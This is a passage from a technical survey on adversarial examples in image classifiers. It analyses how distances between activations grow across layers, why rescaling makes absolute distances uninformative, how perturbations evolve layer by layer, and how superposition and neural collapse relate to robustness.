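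The product is usually a large overestimate, because a difference grows by that much only if it reaches every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3. Each layer has a norm of 3, so the product is 9, but together they multiply every difference by only 1.5.

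Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose the product is by comparing it with the steepest slope they found at any training input, which is a lower limit on the network's largest possible gain. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a related, smaller network, they then searched for steeper slopes at blends of the hardest training images. The slopes there were less than twice as steep, so the true value is probably close to the lower limit.

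Despite this weakness, the product is still widely used. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular limit for large networks because it is easy to compute. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives it in the same form.

The product limits the gain in the worst direction, while the distances measured in 2019 depend on the gains along lines from one real input to another. A layer could have a gain of 2 for most pairs of cat images and 10 for a well-chosen perturbation, or the reverse. Large same-class distances therefore show that the gains between members of a class are large, but not how large the gain for an attack is.

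### What random networks do to distances

Theorists have worked out how the gains behave before training, when the weights are random. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied very wide networks in which each weight has mean 0 and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of inputs to the layer. They found that a layer multiplies the squared length of a small random difference by

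χ = σ² × (average of φ′(z)²),

where φ′(z) is the slope of a unit's response at its weighted sum z. If χ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart exponentially with depth, and Poole and colleagues call the network chaotic. If χ is below 1, they converge.

Their main example was tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. In a tanh network, the length of the activation vectors settles at a fixed value, often within four layers, because no unit's output can go beyond those limits. When two nearby inputs pass through a chaotic network, the distance between their activation vectors therefore grows relative to the vectors' length as well as in absolute terms, and the vectors end up pointing in clearly different directions.

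In ReLU networks without constants, by contrast, small differences between activation vectors grow no faster than the vectors themselves. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for about half of the weighted sums and 0 for the rest, so χ is σ²/2. If σ² is 4.5, χ is 2.25, and both the differences and the vectors grow by a factor of 1.5 per layer, or about 58 over ten layers.

Engineers normally initialize ReLU networks with σ² = 2, which makes χ exactly 1. Researchers were for a time confused about whether distances still grow in that case. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) fed a curve of inputs through random networks, measured its length at each layer, and reported that the length grows exponentially with depth.

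Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that a factor of 2 was missing from the printed formula for ReLU networks. In wide networks with the usual starting weights, the formula without the 2 implies growth of at least 1.41 per layer. With the 2 restored, the minimum is 0.71, which is compatible with no growth at all. Hanin and colleagues then proved that the expected length does not grow. For a network with n₀ inputs, n_L outputs and hidden layers of n₁ to n_{L−1} units, the expected ratio of the final length to the original length is approximately

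√(n_L/n₀) × exp(−⅝(1/n₁ + … + 1/n_{L−1})).

We can apply this to networks of the shape used in 2019 by treating the fourth layer as the output. The exponential factor then reduces the length by only 0.2%, so nearly all of the change comes from the different numbers of dimensions. The expected ratio is 1.14 for MNIST's 784 inputs, 0.58 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 and 4 for the 64 inputs of the other two datasets. A straight line between two inputs becomes a bent path inside the network, and the distance between its ends is at most the path's length. Distances would therefore not rise almost exponentially in an untrained ReLU network of this shape with the usual starting weights. If the 2019 networks started this way, the growth came from training.

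Random ReLU networks also draw inputs together in one sense. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, studied the angle between the activation vectors of two inputs, again with the usual starting weights. In very wide layers, the angle changes from θ to θ′ according to

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

Two vectors at a right angle would be about 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two, 53° after three and 47° after four. If the vectors have equal length, the distance between them falls from 1.41 times that length to 0.80 times over the four layers. Jakub and Nica showed that the angle shrinks even faster in narrower networks.

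Before training, the angle between the activations for a cat and a truck shrinks just as it does for two cats. Activations therefore gather somewhat, relative to a layer's own scale, even without learning. A researcher who wants to attribute the gathering to learning has to compare the trained network with one that has random weights.

*Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) compares distances at the input with distances at the last convolutional layer, using convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Trained networks shrank the distances between the most dissimilar members of a class more than networks with random weights did, and they moved the closest members of different classes further apart. Both effects grew stronger as training went on. The 2019 study does not make this comparison.

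### Why training makes the distances grow

Raghu and colleagues also tracked a convolutional CIFAR-10 network during training. They fed it points along a circular path that passed through two of the images, and measured the path's length at each layer. At the start of training, the length did not grow exponentially with depth. By the end it did, except at the pooling layers and the last layer, and the weights had grown in every layer. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard spread over a batch of images, the normalising layers shortened the path.

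Part of the reason is the loss. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. In a two-class model, doubling the last layer's weights and constants raises a margin of 3 to 6 and lowers the loss from 0.049 to 0.0025 without changing any predicted label. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that no finite weights minimize the loss in this situation, so the weights must grow without limit for the loss to approach zero.

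Larger weights in every layer produce the pattern that Jia and colleagues reported. If we multiply all the weights of a ReLU network by c > 1, and the biases of layer k by cᵏ, the activations of layer k grow by a factor of cᵏ. With c = 2, distances in the first four layers grow by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The final scores all grow by the same factor, which makes the network more confident. But the highest score stays the highest for every input, so the adversarial examples don't change.

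Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analysed training after the network has fitted its data. They considered networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when all their parameters are multiplied by c, which includes ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms. They proved that the size of the parameters grows like (log t)^(1/L), where t is the training time. For four layers, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 training steps would increase the parameters by only 19% and double the output.

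Lyu and Li also studied the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin on any training example divided by the L-th power of the size of the parameters to remove the effect of scaling. They proved that it rises with further training, apart from small fluctuations. Because it is closely related to the distance from the boundary, they expected longer training to make a network more robust.

Their experiments supported this. In one, they trained a network on MNIST until its loss was below 10^−800, which requires margins of more than 1,800 on every training image. Robustness to perturbations of limited Euclidean norm improved noticeably with longer training, on both training and test images. If large internal distances were harmful in themselves, a network should have become less robust as its scale continued to grow.

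Cross-entropy is only part of the explanation. The FOS-CS-5 network got 79.7% of its training data right, so it never reached the stage that these theorems describe. When Khromov and Singh trained small fully connected networks with cross-entropy, the steepest slope at any training input grew by a factor of 63 in a network with 256 units per hidden layer and by a factor of 40 in one with 65,536. They saw similar behaviour with squared error, which does have a finite minimum. With either loss, a network that starts with small random scores has to amplify some differences between inputs to tell the classes apart.

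### Why absolute distance cannot determine vulnerability

Scaling up the whole network changes its confidence, but another rescaling changes the internal distances and leaves every output number the same. This same rescaling made perturbations of the hidden layers ineffective in the networks of 2014.

Take any hidden layer k of a ReLU network, and multiply its weights and constants by 10. For any number z, max(0, 10z) = 10 max(0, z). The new activation vector is therefore

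h′ₖ = max(0, 10Wₖhₖ₋₁ + 10bₖ) = 10hₖ.

Now divide the weights of the next layer by 10 and leave its constants alone. Its weighted sums are

(Wₖ₊₁/10)(10hₖ) + bₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁hₖ + bₖ₊₁,

which is what they were before. Every later layer receives the same numbers as in the original network, and so the scores are identical for every input.

For example, a unit with an output of 0.7 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 2.1 to the next layer. Multiplying the output by 10 and dividing the weight by 10 gives 7 and 0.3, so the unit still contributes 2.1.

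For any two inputs, including two of the same class, the distance at layer k is now ‖10hₖ(x) − 10hₖ(x′)‖₂, ten times what it was. The network still gives the same output for every input, including every perturbed image, so it has the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy as before.

The factor can be any positive number, and each hidden layer can have its own. Multiplying the weights of each layer k by cₖ/cₖ₋₁ and its constants by cₖ multiplies the distances at that layer by cₖ, where c is 1 for the input and the output. Factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 make constant distances grow exponentially over four layers, and the inverse factors remove that growth.

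If an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one have the same number of layers, we can also rescale one of them until its average same-class distance matches the other's at every hidden layer. The two remain as different in robustness as they were. So a network's average hidden-layer distances can take any values without a change in its robustness, and networks with the same average distances can have very different robustness.

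Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this rescaling in another debate. Some researchers believed that networks perform better on new data if their loss is "flat", meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect it. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can change several common measures of flatness at will without changing the network's predictions. They noted that convolutional layers, leaky ReLU units and maxout units can be rescaled in the same way. Sigmoid and tanh units cannot, because multiplying their weighted sums by 10 does not multiply their outputs by 10.

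The proof allows for a correlation in practice. Among networks trained in the same way, those with larger internal distances might be easier to fool. If so, the cause would have to be some property that rescaling does not change.

### What to divide by

At the output, the margin should be compared with the gain. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least m (the margin), and a perturbation changes the vector of scores by at most G (the gain) times the perturbation's Euclidean norm. An attacker then needs a perturbation with a norm of at least m/(√2 G) to change the predicted class. If m is 10 and G is 5, this bound is 1.41. Doubling all the scores doubles both m and G, so the bound stays the same.

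A distance between activations inside the network is meaningful only when compared with another measurement from the same layer. Researchers studying how well networks perform on new data have already reached this conclusion. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) reports that margins at hidden layers fail to predict the gap between training and test accuracy without proper normalisation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* describes later methods that divide a hidden layer's margins by a measure of how widely its activations vary, or an output margin by its gradient.

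The relative displacement is the distance a perturbation moves the activation vector, divided by the typical same-class distance at that layer. It shows whether the perturbation becomes large inside the network. To measure how widely a class is spread, we can divide its same-class spread by the separation between classes at that layer, which gives the relative spread. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 changes neither ratio, because the factor cancels.

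These ratios are still partly ambiguous, because each unit in a ReLU network can also be rescaled by its own factor. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the rule, which applies the one above to a single unit's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights. For example, suppose a layer has two units. Unit A gives 1 for cats and 3 for trucks, while unit B typically differs by 1 between two images of the same class and has the same average for both classes. The same-class distance is 1 and the class averages are 2 apart, so the relative spread is 0.5. Multiplying unit B's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the relative spread to 5, although the network still computes exactly the same function.

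The product of layer norms can also change when a network's weights are rescaled in a way that leaves its output the same. If two layers each pass on two non-negative numbers unchanged, the product of their norms is 1. Multiplying one hidden unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product to 10, though the output is the same. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) argues that a good limit should not change under such rescaling, and develops one on how much changing a network's weights can change its output.

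Units that have no effect on later layers can also inflate the distances. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) constructs networks with identical outputs but different internal activations by adding units whose outgoing weights are zero. The activation of such a unit can vary enormously among cat images and make the class look scattered, but it doesn't affect any label.

One remedy is to weight each unit by its influence on the next layer. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing unneeded units from networks, shows that rescaling a unit changes its variance but not the product of its variance and the squared length of its outgoing weights. Weighting distances the same way means multiplying each unit's squared difference by the squared length of its outgoing weights before summing. Unit B then contributes the same amount before and after the rescaling, and a unit whose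 outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing. The ratio of two such distances from the same layer does not depend on the scale of the layer or of its individual units.

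## What happens to an adversarial perturbation as it passes through the layers

### Relative displacement

Relative displacement links attacks to same-class distances. For an input x and a perturbation η, its value at layer k is

rₖ = ‖hₖ(x + η) − hₖ(x)‖₂ / dₖ,

where hₖ gives the activation vector and dₖ is the typical same-class distance at that layer.

Suppose two photographs of cats are typically 20 apart at the input and the perturbation has a length of 0.5, so the relative displacement r is 0.5/20 = 0.025. At a later layer, the two photographs are typically 200 apart and the altered photograph is 50 away from its original, so r is 0.25. The distance between photographs has grown 10 times and the perturbation's effect 100 times, so r has grown 10 times. If both had grown 100 times, r would still be 0.025.

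Same-class distance appears only in the denominator. Taken alone, the growth that Jia and colleagues observed therefore makes a perturbation relatively smaller.

A large relative displacement does not guarantee a wrong label, because the direction of the movement also matters. When r is 1, the altered photo is as far from the original as a photo of another cat typically is, and a good network labels most other cats correctly. The main layer-by-layer studies report close substitutes for r, and some also track which class the altered image approaches.

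### Adversarial perturbations and random noise

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured how perturbations grow from layer to layer while building a denoiser, a network that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier. For an altered image x′, their measure at layer k is

Eₖ = ‖hₖ(x′) − hₖ(x)‖₁ / ‖hₖ(x)‖₁,

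where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. It divides by the size of the activation vector, not by the same-class distance, and the two can differ a lot. If the activation vectors have a size of 100 and two cats are 20 apart, a displacement of 10 is 10% of the vector's size but half of the same-class distance.

E was measured at each layer of the image classifier Inception v3 and averaged over 30 ImageNet photographs attacked with four FGSM steps and a budget of 16/255. The adversarial perturbation grew from layer to layer, and at the top layer its effect was far larger than that of Gaussian noise.

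A denoiser trained to restore the original pixels cut the average pixel difference from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew as it passed through the network, and at the top layer it was almost as large as the untreated one. Liao and colleagues then trained a denoiser to restore the classifier's final scores instead of the pixels. Its output differed more from the original photograph than the attacked image did, but the remaining perturbation's effect at the top layer was close to that of random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%.

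The attacker in these tests did not take the denoiser into account, so 69.2% is not a robust accuracy. The comparison still shows that a perturbation's size in pixels can be a poor guide to its size at the top of the network, and that the predicted label depends on the size at the top.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) comes closer to measuring relative displacement. It reports the average distance from an adversarial image's activation vector at the last convolutional layer to the vectors of real images of its original class. The distance is scaled so that a real image of that class would average 1. This ratio was above 1 for many adversarial images. The same ratio for the attacker's target class was well below 1 for the great majority of adversarial images.

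The ratio for the original class understates the movement because it starts at 1 rather than 0. If a perturbation moves an activation vector in a direction unrelated to the differences within the class, the ratio becomes about √(1 + r²), where r is the relative displacement. The ratio is only 1.12 when r is 0.5 and 1.41 when r is 1, so even a value slightly above 1 may reflect a substantial displacement.

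### From the right class to the wrong one

Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, followed adversarial examples through every hidden layer of three small networks. Two classified MNIST digits, with 98.0% and 98.9% accuracy, and a convolutional network classified CIFAR-10 images with 87.2% accuracy. They attacked each network in four ways, each designed to keep a different measure of the perturbation small: the number of altered pixels, the sum of the absolute changes, the Euclidean norm, or the max norm, for which they used PGD.

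On average, the altered images moved slowly away from their correct class and, in later layers, towards the wrong one. Raw distances are hard to compare between layers of different sizes, so Pócoš and colleagues also counted neighbours, which gives a measure that does not depend on a layer's scale. For a 4 that the network misclassified as a 9, they found the closest activation vectors among the training 4s and 9s at each layer and recorded the share that were 4s.

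In the first layers, most of the neighbours came from the correct class, whatever the attack. For PGD examples, almost all the neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers in the CIFAR-10 network and the fully connected MNIST network, but only at the end in the convolutional MNIST network. Examples made to minimise the Euclidean norm or the sum of changes often still had more neighbours from the correct class near the last hidden layer, although the network mislabelled them.

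Pócoš and colleagues attribute these differences to the norms, but the attacks also differed in strength. On CIFAR-10 the average perturbation had a Euclidean norm of 1.46 for PGD and 0.21 for the Euclidean attack. An attack that minimizes the change tends to stop just across the decision boundary, where an image can easily have more neighbours on the side it came from. A wrong label therefore does not require a large displacement inside the network, which counts against any explanation in which adversarial examples must move as far as ordinary images are from each other.

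### How the growth depends on depth

If every layer multiplied a perturbation by the same factor above 1, deeper networks would be exponentially more sensitive. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by treating a network as a dynamical system, with depth in the role of time. Kent's susceptibility ratio measures how far an image and its altered copy drift apart in total:

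ψ = |f(x + η) − f(x)| / |η|,

where f gives the network's scores and |v| is the root mean square of the entries of v, which keeps vectors of different lengths comparable. The attacker picks η to change the scores as much as possible. A network's overall ratio is the geometric mean over many images and perturbation sizes.

In an 18-layer ResNet trained on photographs of food, tiny adversarial perturbations grew about 747 times between input and output, an average factor of 1.44 per layer. At that rate, they would grow more than 10²⁴ times over 152 layers. But the measured ratio was 847 for the 152-layer ResNet and 781 for the 18-layer one, so depth made almost no difference to the total growth.

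Kent also built plain convolutional networks of different depths. The table gives the susceptibility ratios for those with 32 channels per layer.

| Layers | Random weights, random inputs | Trained, food photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1,470 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2,144 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

With random weights, the ratio grew roughly exponentially up to 32 layers and then dipped. Kent did not expect the dip and did not explain it. In the trained networks, the ratio rose only about fivefold between 2 and 32 layers and then fell. Even the shallowest trained network was more sensitive than any of the random ones, though the trained and random networks also had different inputs.

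The susceptibility ratio was strongly correlated with vulnerability. For perturbations of size 0.01, its correlation with accuracy under attack was −0.911. This is some of the better evidence that amplification inside a network is related to vulnerability, but the ratio depends on the scale of the network's scores, which doesn't affect its adversarial examples. The correlation can hold despite this because Kent trained all the networks the same way, which probably gave them scores of similar size.

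Kent's own estimate of a safe perturbation size removes this dependence by dividing the distance to the nearest tie between classes by the susceptibility ratio. If the two highest of five scores are 2.1 and 0.6, the nearest tie is at 1.35 each, a root-mean-square distance of 0.474. Dividing by a ratio of 25 gives an estimate of 0.019. This is too high to guarantee safety, as Kent acknowledges, because the ratio is an average and the attacker needs only one unusually sensitive direction.

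### Early layers or late ones

Researchers disagree about which layers make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that the early layers do. They divided each of four networks, two ResNets and two of the older VGG design, into six blocks. They trained a whole network either normally or adversarially, then reset some blocks and retrained only those using the other method. They measured robustness with a 200-step PGD attack.

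On CIFAR-10, networks were robust only if their early blocks had gone through adversarial training. Adversarially retraining only the late blocks of an ordinary network did not make it robust. Normal retraining of just the first two blocks of an adversarially trained network removed its robustness but barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images. Retraining a ResNet-18 layer by layer improved robustness most at the first layer, and the gains levelled off after seven layers. In the only ImageNet network tested, a ResNet-50, the middle blocks also mattered.

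Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted activation vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. In an ordinary network, the distributions of clean and attacked images already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, they nearly matched. But t-SNE does not preserve distances, so these plots cannot show how large the early shift was.

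*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its experiments used ResNet152 models pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When an attack changed the network's final label, the activations at intermediate layers still largely indicated the original class. Attacks on one intermediate layer had little effect on the class indicated by earlier or later layers.

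Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, measured how much an attack changes each layer as a whole. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two sets of activation vectors for the same batch of images:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Here each row of X is the activation vector of a clean image, and the corresponding row of Y is the activation vector of its attacked copy. Each matrix has its average row subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the attack leaves the arrangement of the images unchanged, apart from a rotation or an overall change of scale, and near zero if the attack completely destroys the arrangement.

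In ordinary networks, CKA stayed high over the early layers (up to the first third of the network on two sets of ImageNet photographs) and fell to almost zero by the end. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers. These results support the 2024 paper on where the visible damage occurs, and they fit Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that adversarial training changes how a network handles a perturbation well before its last layers.

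These results are compatible, because a small change in an early layer can cause a large change in a later one. Suppose an early layer has two units. Unit A outputs 10 for cats and 0 for trucks, and unit B outputs between 0 and 0.1 for every ordinary photograph. An attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat so that unit B outputs 1. A classifier applied to this layer relies on unit A, so it still outputs "cat". CKA stays close to 1, since nearly all the variation between images is in unit A. Yet a plot could separate the attacked photographs from the clean ones, because unit B never outputs 1 for a clean photograph. If the later layers compute A − 20B and output "cat" when the result is positive, the perturbation lowers the score from about 10 to −10, and the network misclassifies the photograph.

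The later layers in this example could learn to ignore unit B, so the example does not explain why retraining the late blocks failed. The experiments differ in what they allow the attacker to do. In the 2024 paper, the attacker faces a fixed network and uses the easiest attack, which evidently relies on the last layers. Siddiqui and Breuel attacked each network again after retraining it. If retraining blocks the easiest attack, the attacker can look for other changes that the early layers let through, including ones that do make an intermediate layer indicate the wrong class.

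### Giving one image the activations of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that such changes exist. Instead of aiming for a wrong label, they chose a source image x, a target image t of another class and a hidden layer k. They then searched for an image x′ that

minimises ‖hₖ(x′) − hₖ(t)‖₂, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The resulting image looks like the source, but its activation vector is close to the target's. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attack worked on four networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and on photographs of both objects and places. Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed images from the activation vectors. The reconstructions resembled the target rather than the input image.

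At the chosen layer, a successful attack of this kind moves the image's activations about as far as the distance between the source and the target. The relative displacement is then roughly a between-class distance divided by a same-class distance, even though a person sees no change in the image. Since intermediate layers can be moved this far, robustness cannot explain why an ordinary attack may leave their activations resembling those of the original class.

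*Mimic and Fool* (2019) drops the requirement that the altered image resemble any particular source. Its attack starts from a black image and adjusts the pixels until a network's features match those of a chosen photograph. A variant starts from the same photograph each time and changes it slightly to imitate the features of many quite different photographs, producing images that all look alike to a person. For one of the networks, the features were just 2,048 numbers. If the match is exact, a model that receives only these features cannot tell the imitation from the real photograph, whatever its task.

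So two images can look the same and have distant activation vectors, or look different and have nearby ones. The same-class distances from 2019 describe where the activations of ordinary images lie, but they don't limit where an attacker can move an image's activations.

### Features that share directions

None of this explains why the layers should amplify an attacker's perturbation so much more than noise. One proposal comes from interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network represent. Researchers in this field often assume that a network represents each feature of its input, such as fur or a wheel, by a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then a sum

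h = a₁v₁ + … + a_M v_M,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A layer with m units has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of the directions have to overlap, a situation known as superposition. With directions of length 1, a later layer that reads feature j gets

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢcᵢ over all other features i),

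where cᵢ = vⱼ·vᵢ is the overlap between features i and j. The sum in brackets is interference. An ordinary image contains few of the possible features, so its interference is small, and the network can learn negative constants that suppress it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) develops an idea that Elhage and colleagues raised in 2022. An attacker slightly activates many features that overlap with a target feature, giving each activation δᵢ the same sign as the overlap cᵢ. Each contribution δᵢcᵢ to the target is negligible, but the contributions add up. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and the attacker activates each by 0.1, each contributes 0.005, for a total of 0.5. With random signs, the total would typically be 0.05. The false activations then enter the next layer, where the attacker can exploit further overlaps.

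This is the same sum of small terms as in the 2014 argument, but over features instead of pixels. In that argument, the network's sensitivity to so many unrelated patterns is an assumption, and superposition adds a possible reason for it. Superposition also suggests why layers might stretch a perturbation more than they stretch the difference between two ordinary photographs of cats, since there is no reason to expect the features that distinguish the photographs to interfere in the same direction.

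The type of budget matters here as it did in 2014. Suppose a layer of 20 units has 100 features, whose directions have length 1 and are spread evenly, and the attacker can set the strengths of the features directly. Under a Euclidean budget, the best attack moves the reading of one feature √(100/20), or about 2.2, times as far as it could without overlaps. Under a max-norm budget, the factor is about 21 if all the overlaps are equally large.

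Gorton and Lewis tested the proposal on toy networks of this size, which compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and try to reconstruct them. When features are rarely present, such a network learns to represent more of them than it has units. The researchers trained 30 networks, varying how often features were present, and attacked each with perturbations whose Euclidean length was at most 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped once, where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered both. In one comparison, the average overlap between features in an ordinary network was twice that in a robust one.

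No one can measure superposition directly in a realistic network. For ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector by combining a small number of learned directions. The approximations were more accurate for more robust models, which they took as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because discarding fine detail might also make a robust network's activations simpler.

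They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active in 100,000 images, before and after an attack.

| Stage of ResNet18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Both attacks activated extra features at every stage. Under PGD, the increase grew from 12% after the first convolution to almost threefold at the last stage, which fits both the proposed build-up across layers and the late collapse in CKA. Under FGSM, the relative increase was largest near the input and almost zero at the end.

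Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked with a task whose correct answer they could recalculate after any perturbation. Each input contains several numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers, h = Wx, and gives class c the score u_c·h, where the vector u_c belongs to that class. To raise the score of class t over that of class s as much as possible within a Euclidean budget, the attacker uses a perturbation proportional to

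Wᵀ(u_t − u_s).

The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the network is linear and the formula is its gradient. A gradient attack should therefore follow the formula with or without superposition.

In a control experiment, Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example under any of the limits on perturbation size they tried. Such a network can compute every class total separately, so a perturbation that changes its answer also changes the correct answer. With fewer dimensions, it can only approximate the totals, and the attacker looks for inputs on which the approximation fails. This shows that superposition can be enough to cause adversarial examples,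 though Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary.

The same experiments suggest why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. Strong correlations between the features forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

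Stevinson and colleagues then moved to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and narrowed the layer before the class scores. For an attack that turns a truck into a car, the overlaps between the class vectors predict how the scores of the eight other CIFAR-10 classes should change. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Some of this follows from the geometry, because ten scores determined by two numbers have little freedom to change independently. The correlation also doesn't measure how easily an attack succeeds.

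Without a narrow layer, the correlation depended on weight decay. With strong weight decay, 95% of the variation in the activations lay in 6 dimensions, and the correlation was 0.79. With the weakest weight decay, the same share of the variation took up 29 dimensions, and the correlation was 0.14. So overlap between class vectors explains little about attacks on the least compressed of these networks. Overlap between features in earlier layers may explain more, but Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results there, because no one knows in advance which features those layers represent.

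## Spread relative to class separation, and its relation to robustness

In trained networks, relative spread falls with depth, whereas Jia and colleagues reported that absolute distances grow with depth. Most of the comparisons do not show the low relative spread in robust networks and robust classes that we would expect if widely scattered classes made a network easier to fool.

### Measuring relative spread

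The variation among activation vectors at a layer has two parts. Write μ_c for the average activation vector of class c and μ for the average over all inputs, with equally many inputs per class. The within-class covariance matrix describes how vectors vary around their own class average, and the between-class covariance matrix describes how the class averages vary around the overall average:

Σ_W = average over inputs of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

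Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here tr(Σ_W) is the mean squared distance from an activation vector to its class average, and tr(Σ_B) is the mean squared distance from a class average to the overall average. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) uses the simplest measure of relative spread, which is their ratio:

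D = tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_B).

The mean squared distance between two random members of a class is twice their mean squared distance from the class average, so the numerator gives much the same information as the 2019 same-class distances.

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit A averages 10 for cats and 4 for trucks, with a variance of 1 within each class. Unit B averages 5 for both, with a variance of 4. Each class average is 3 away from the overall average, so tr(Σ_B) is 3² = 9. The variances within classes give tr(Σ_W) = 1 + 4 = 5, so D is 5/9, or 0.56. If a deeper layer doubles all the differences within classes and moves the class averages ten times as far apart, D falls to 20/900, or 0.022, even though the activations for two cats are twice as far apart.

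Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, used a different ratio, tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where C is the number of classes. The pseudo-inverse Σ_B† inverts Σ_B in the directions in which the class averages differ and is zero in all others. In the two-unit example, unit B contributes nothing, so the measure is (1/9)/2, or 0.056. Multiplying unit B's output by 10 would raise D from 0.56 to about 45 but leave this measure unchanged. Rescaling a single unit can change the measure in other cases, but the measure ignores variation that cannot help tell the classes apart.

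### Relative spread falls with depth and with training

*How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that a related measure falls steadily from layer to layer on fairly simple data such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The measure also falls over tens of layers in deep belief networks, which learn without class labels, so the trend does not depend entirely on training a network to separate classes.

Hangfeng He and Weijie Su reported in 2022 that each layer of a trained network reduces relative spread by roughly the same factor. With a factor of 0.5, six layers would reduce a relative spread of 8 to 0.125. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this pattern. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* shows a similar fall in linear and ReLU networks of several depths, and proves that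 D falls at least geometrically in linear networks that meet certain conditions.

Relative spread can fall geometrically despite the almost exponential growth in distance that Jia and colleagues saw. For example, if each layer multiplies same-class distances by 3 and the distances between class averages by 4, after four layers the same-class distances are 81 times larger, the class averages are 256 times further apart, and D is about a tenth of what it was. Jia and colleagues did not compute relative spread, so we don't know whether this happened in their networks.

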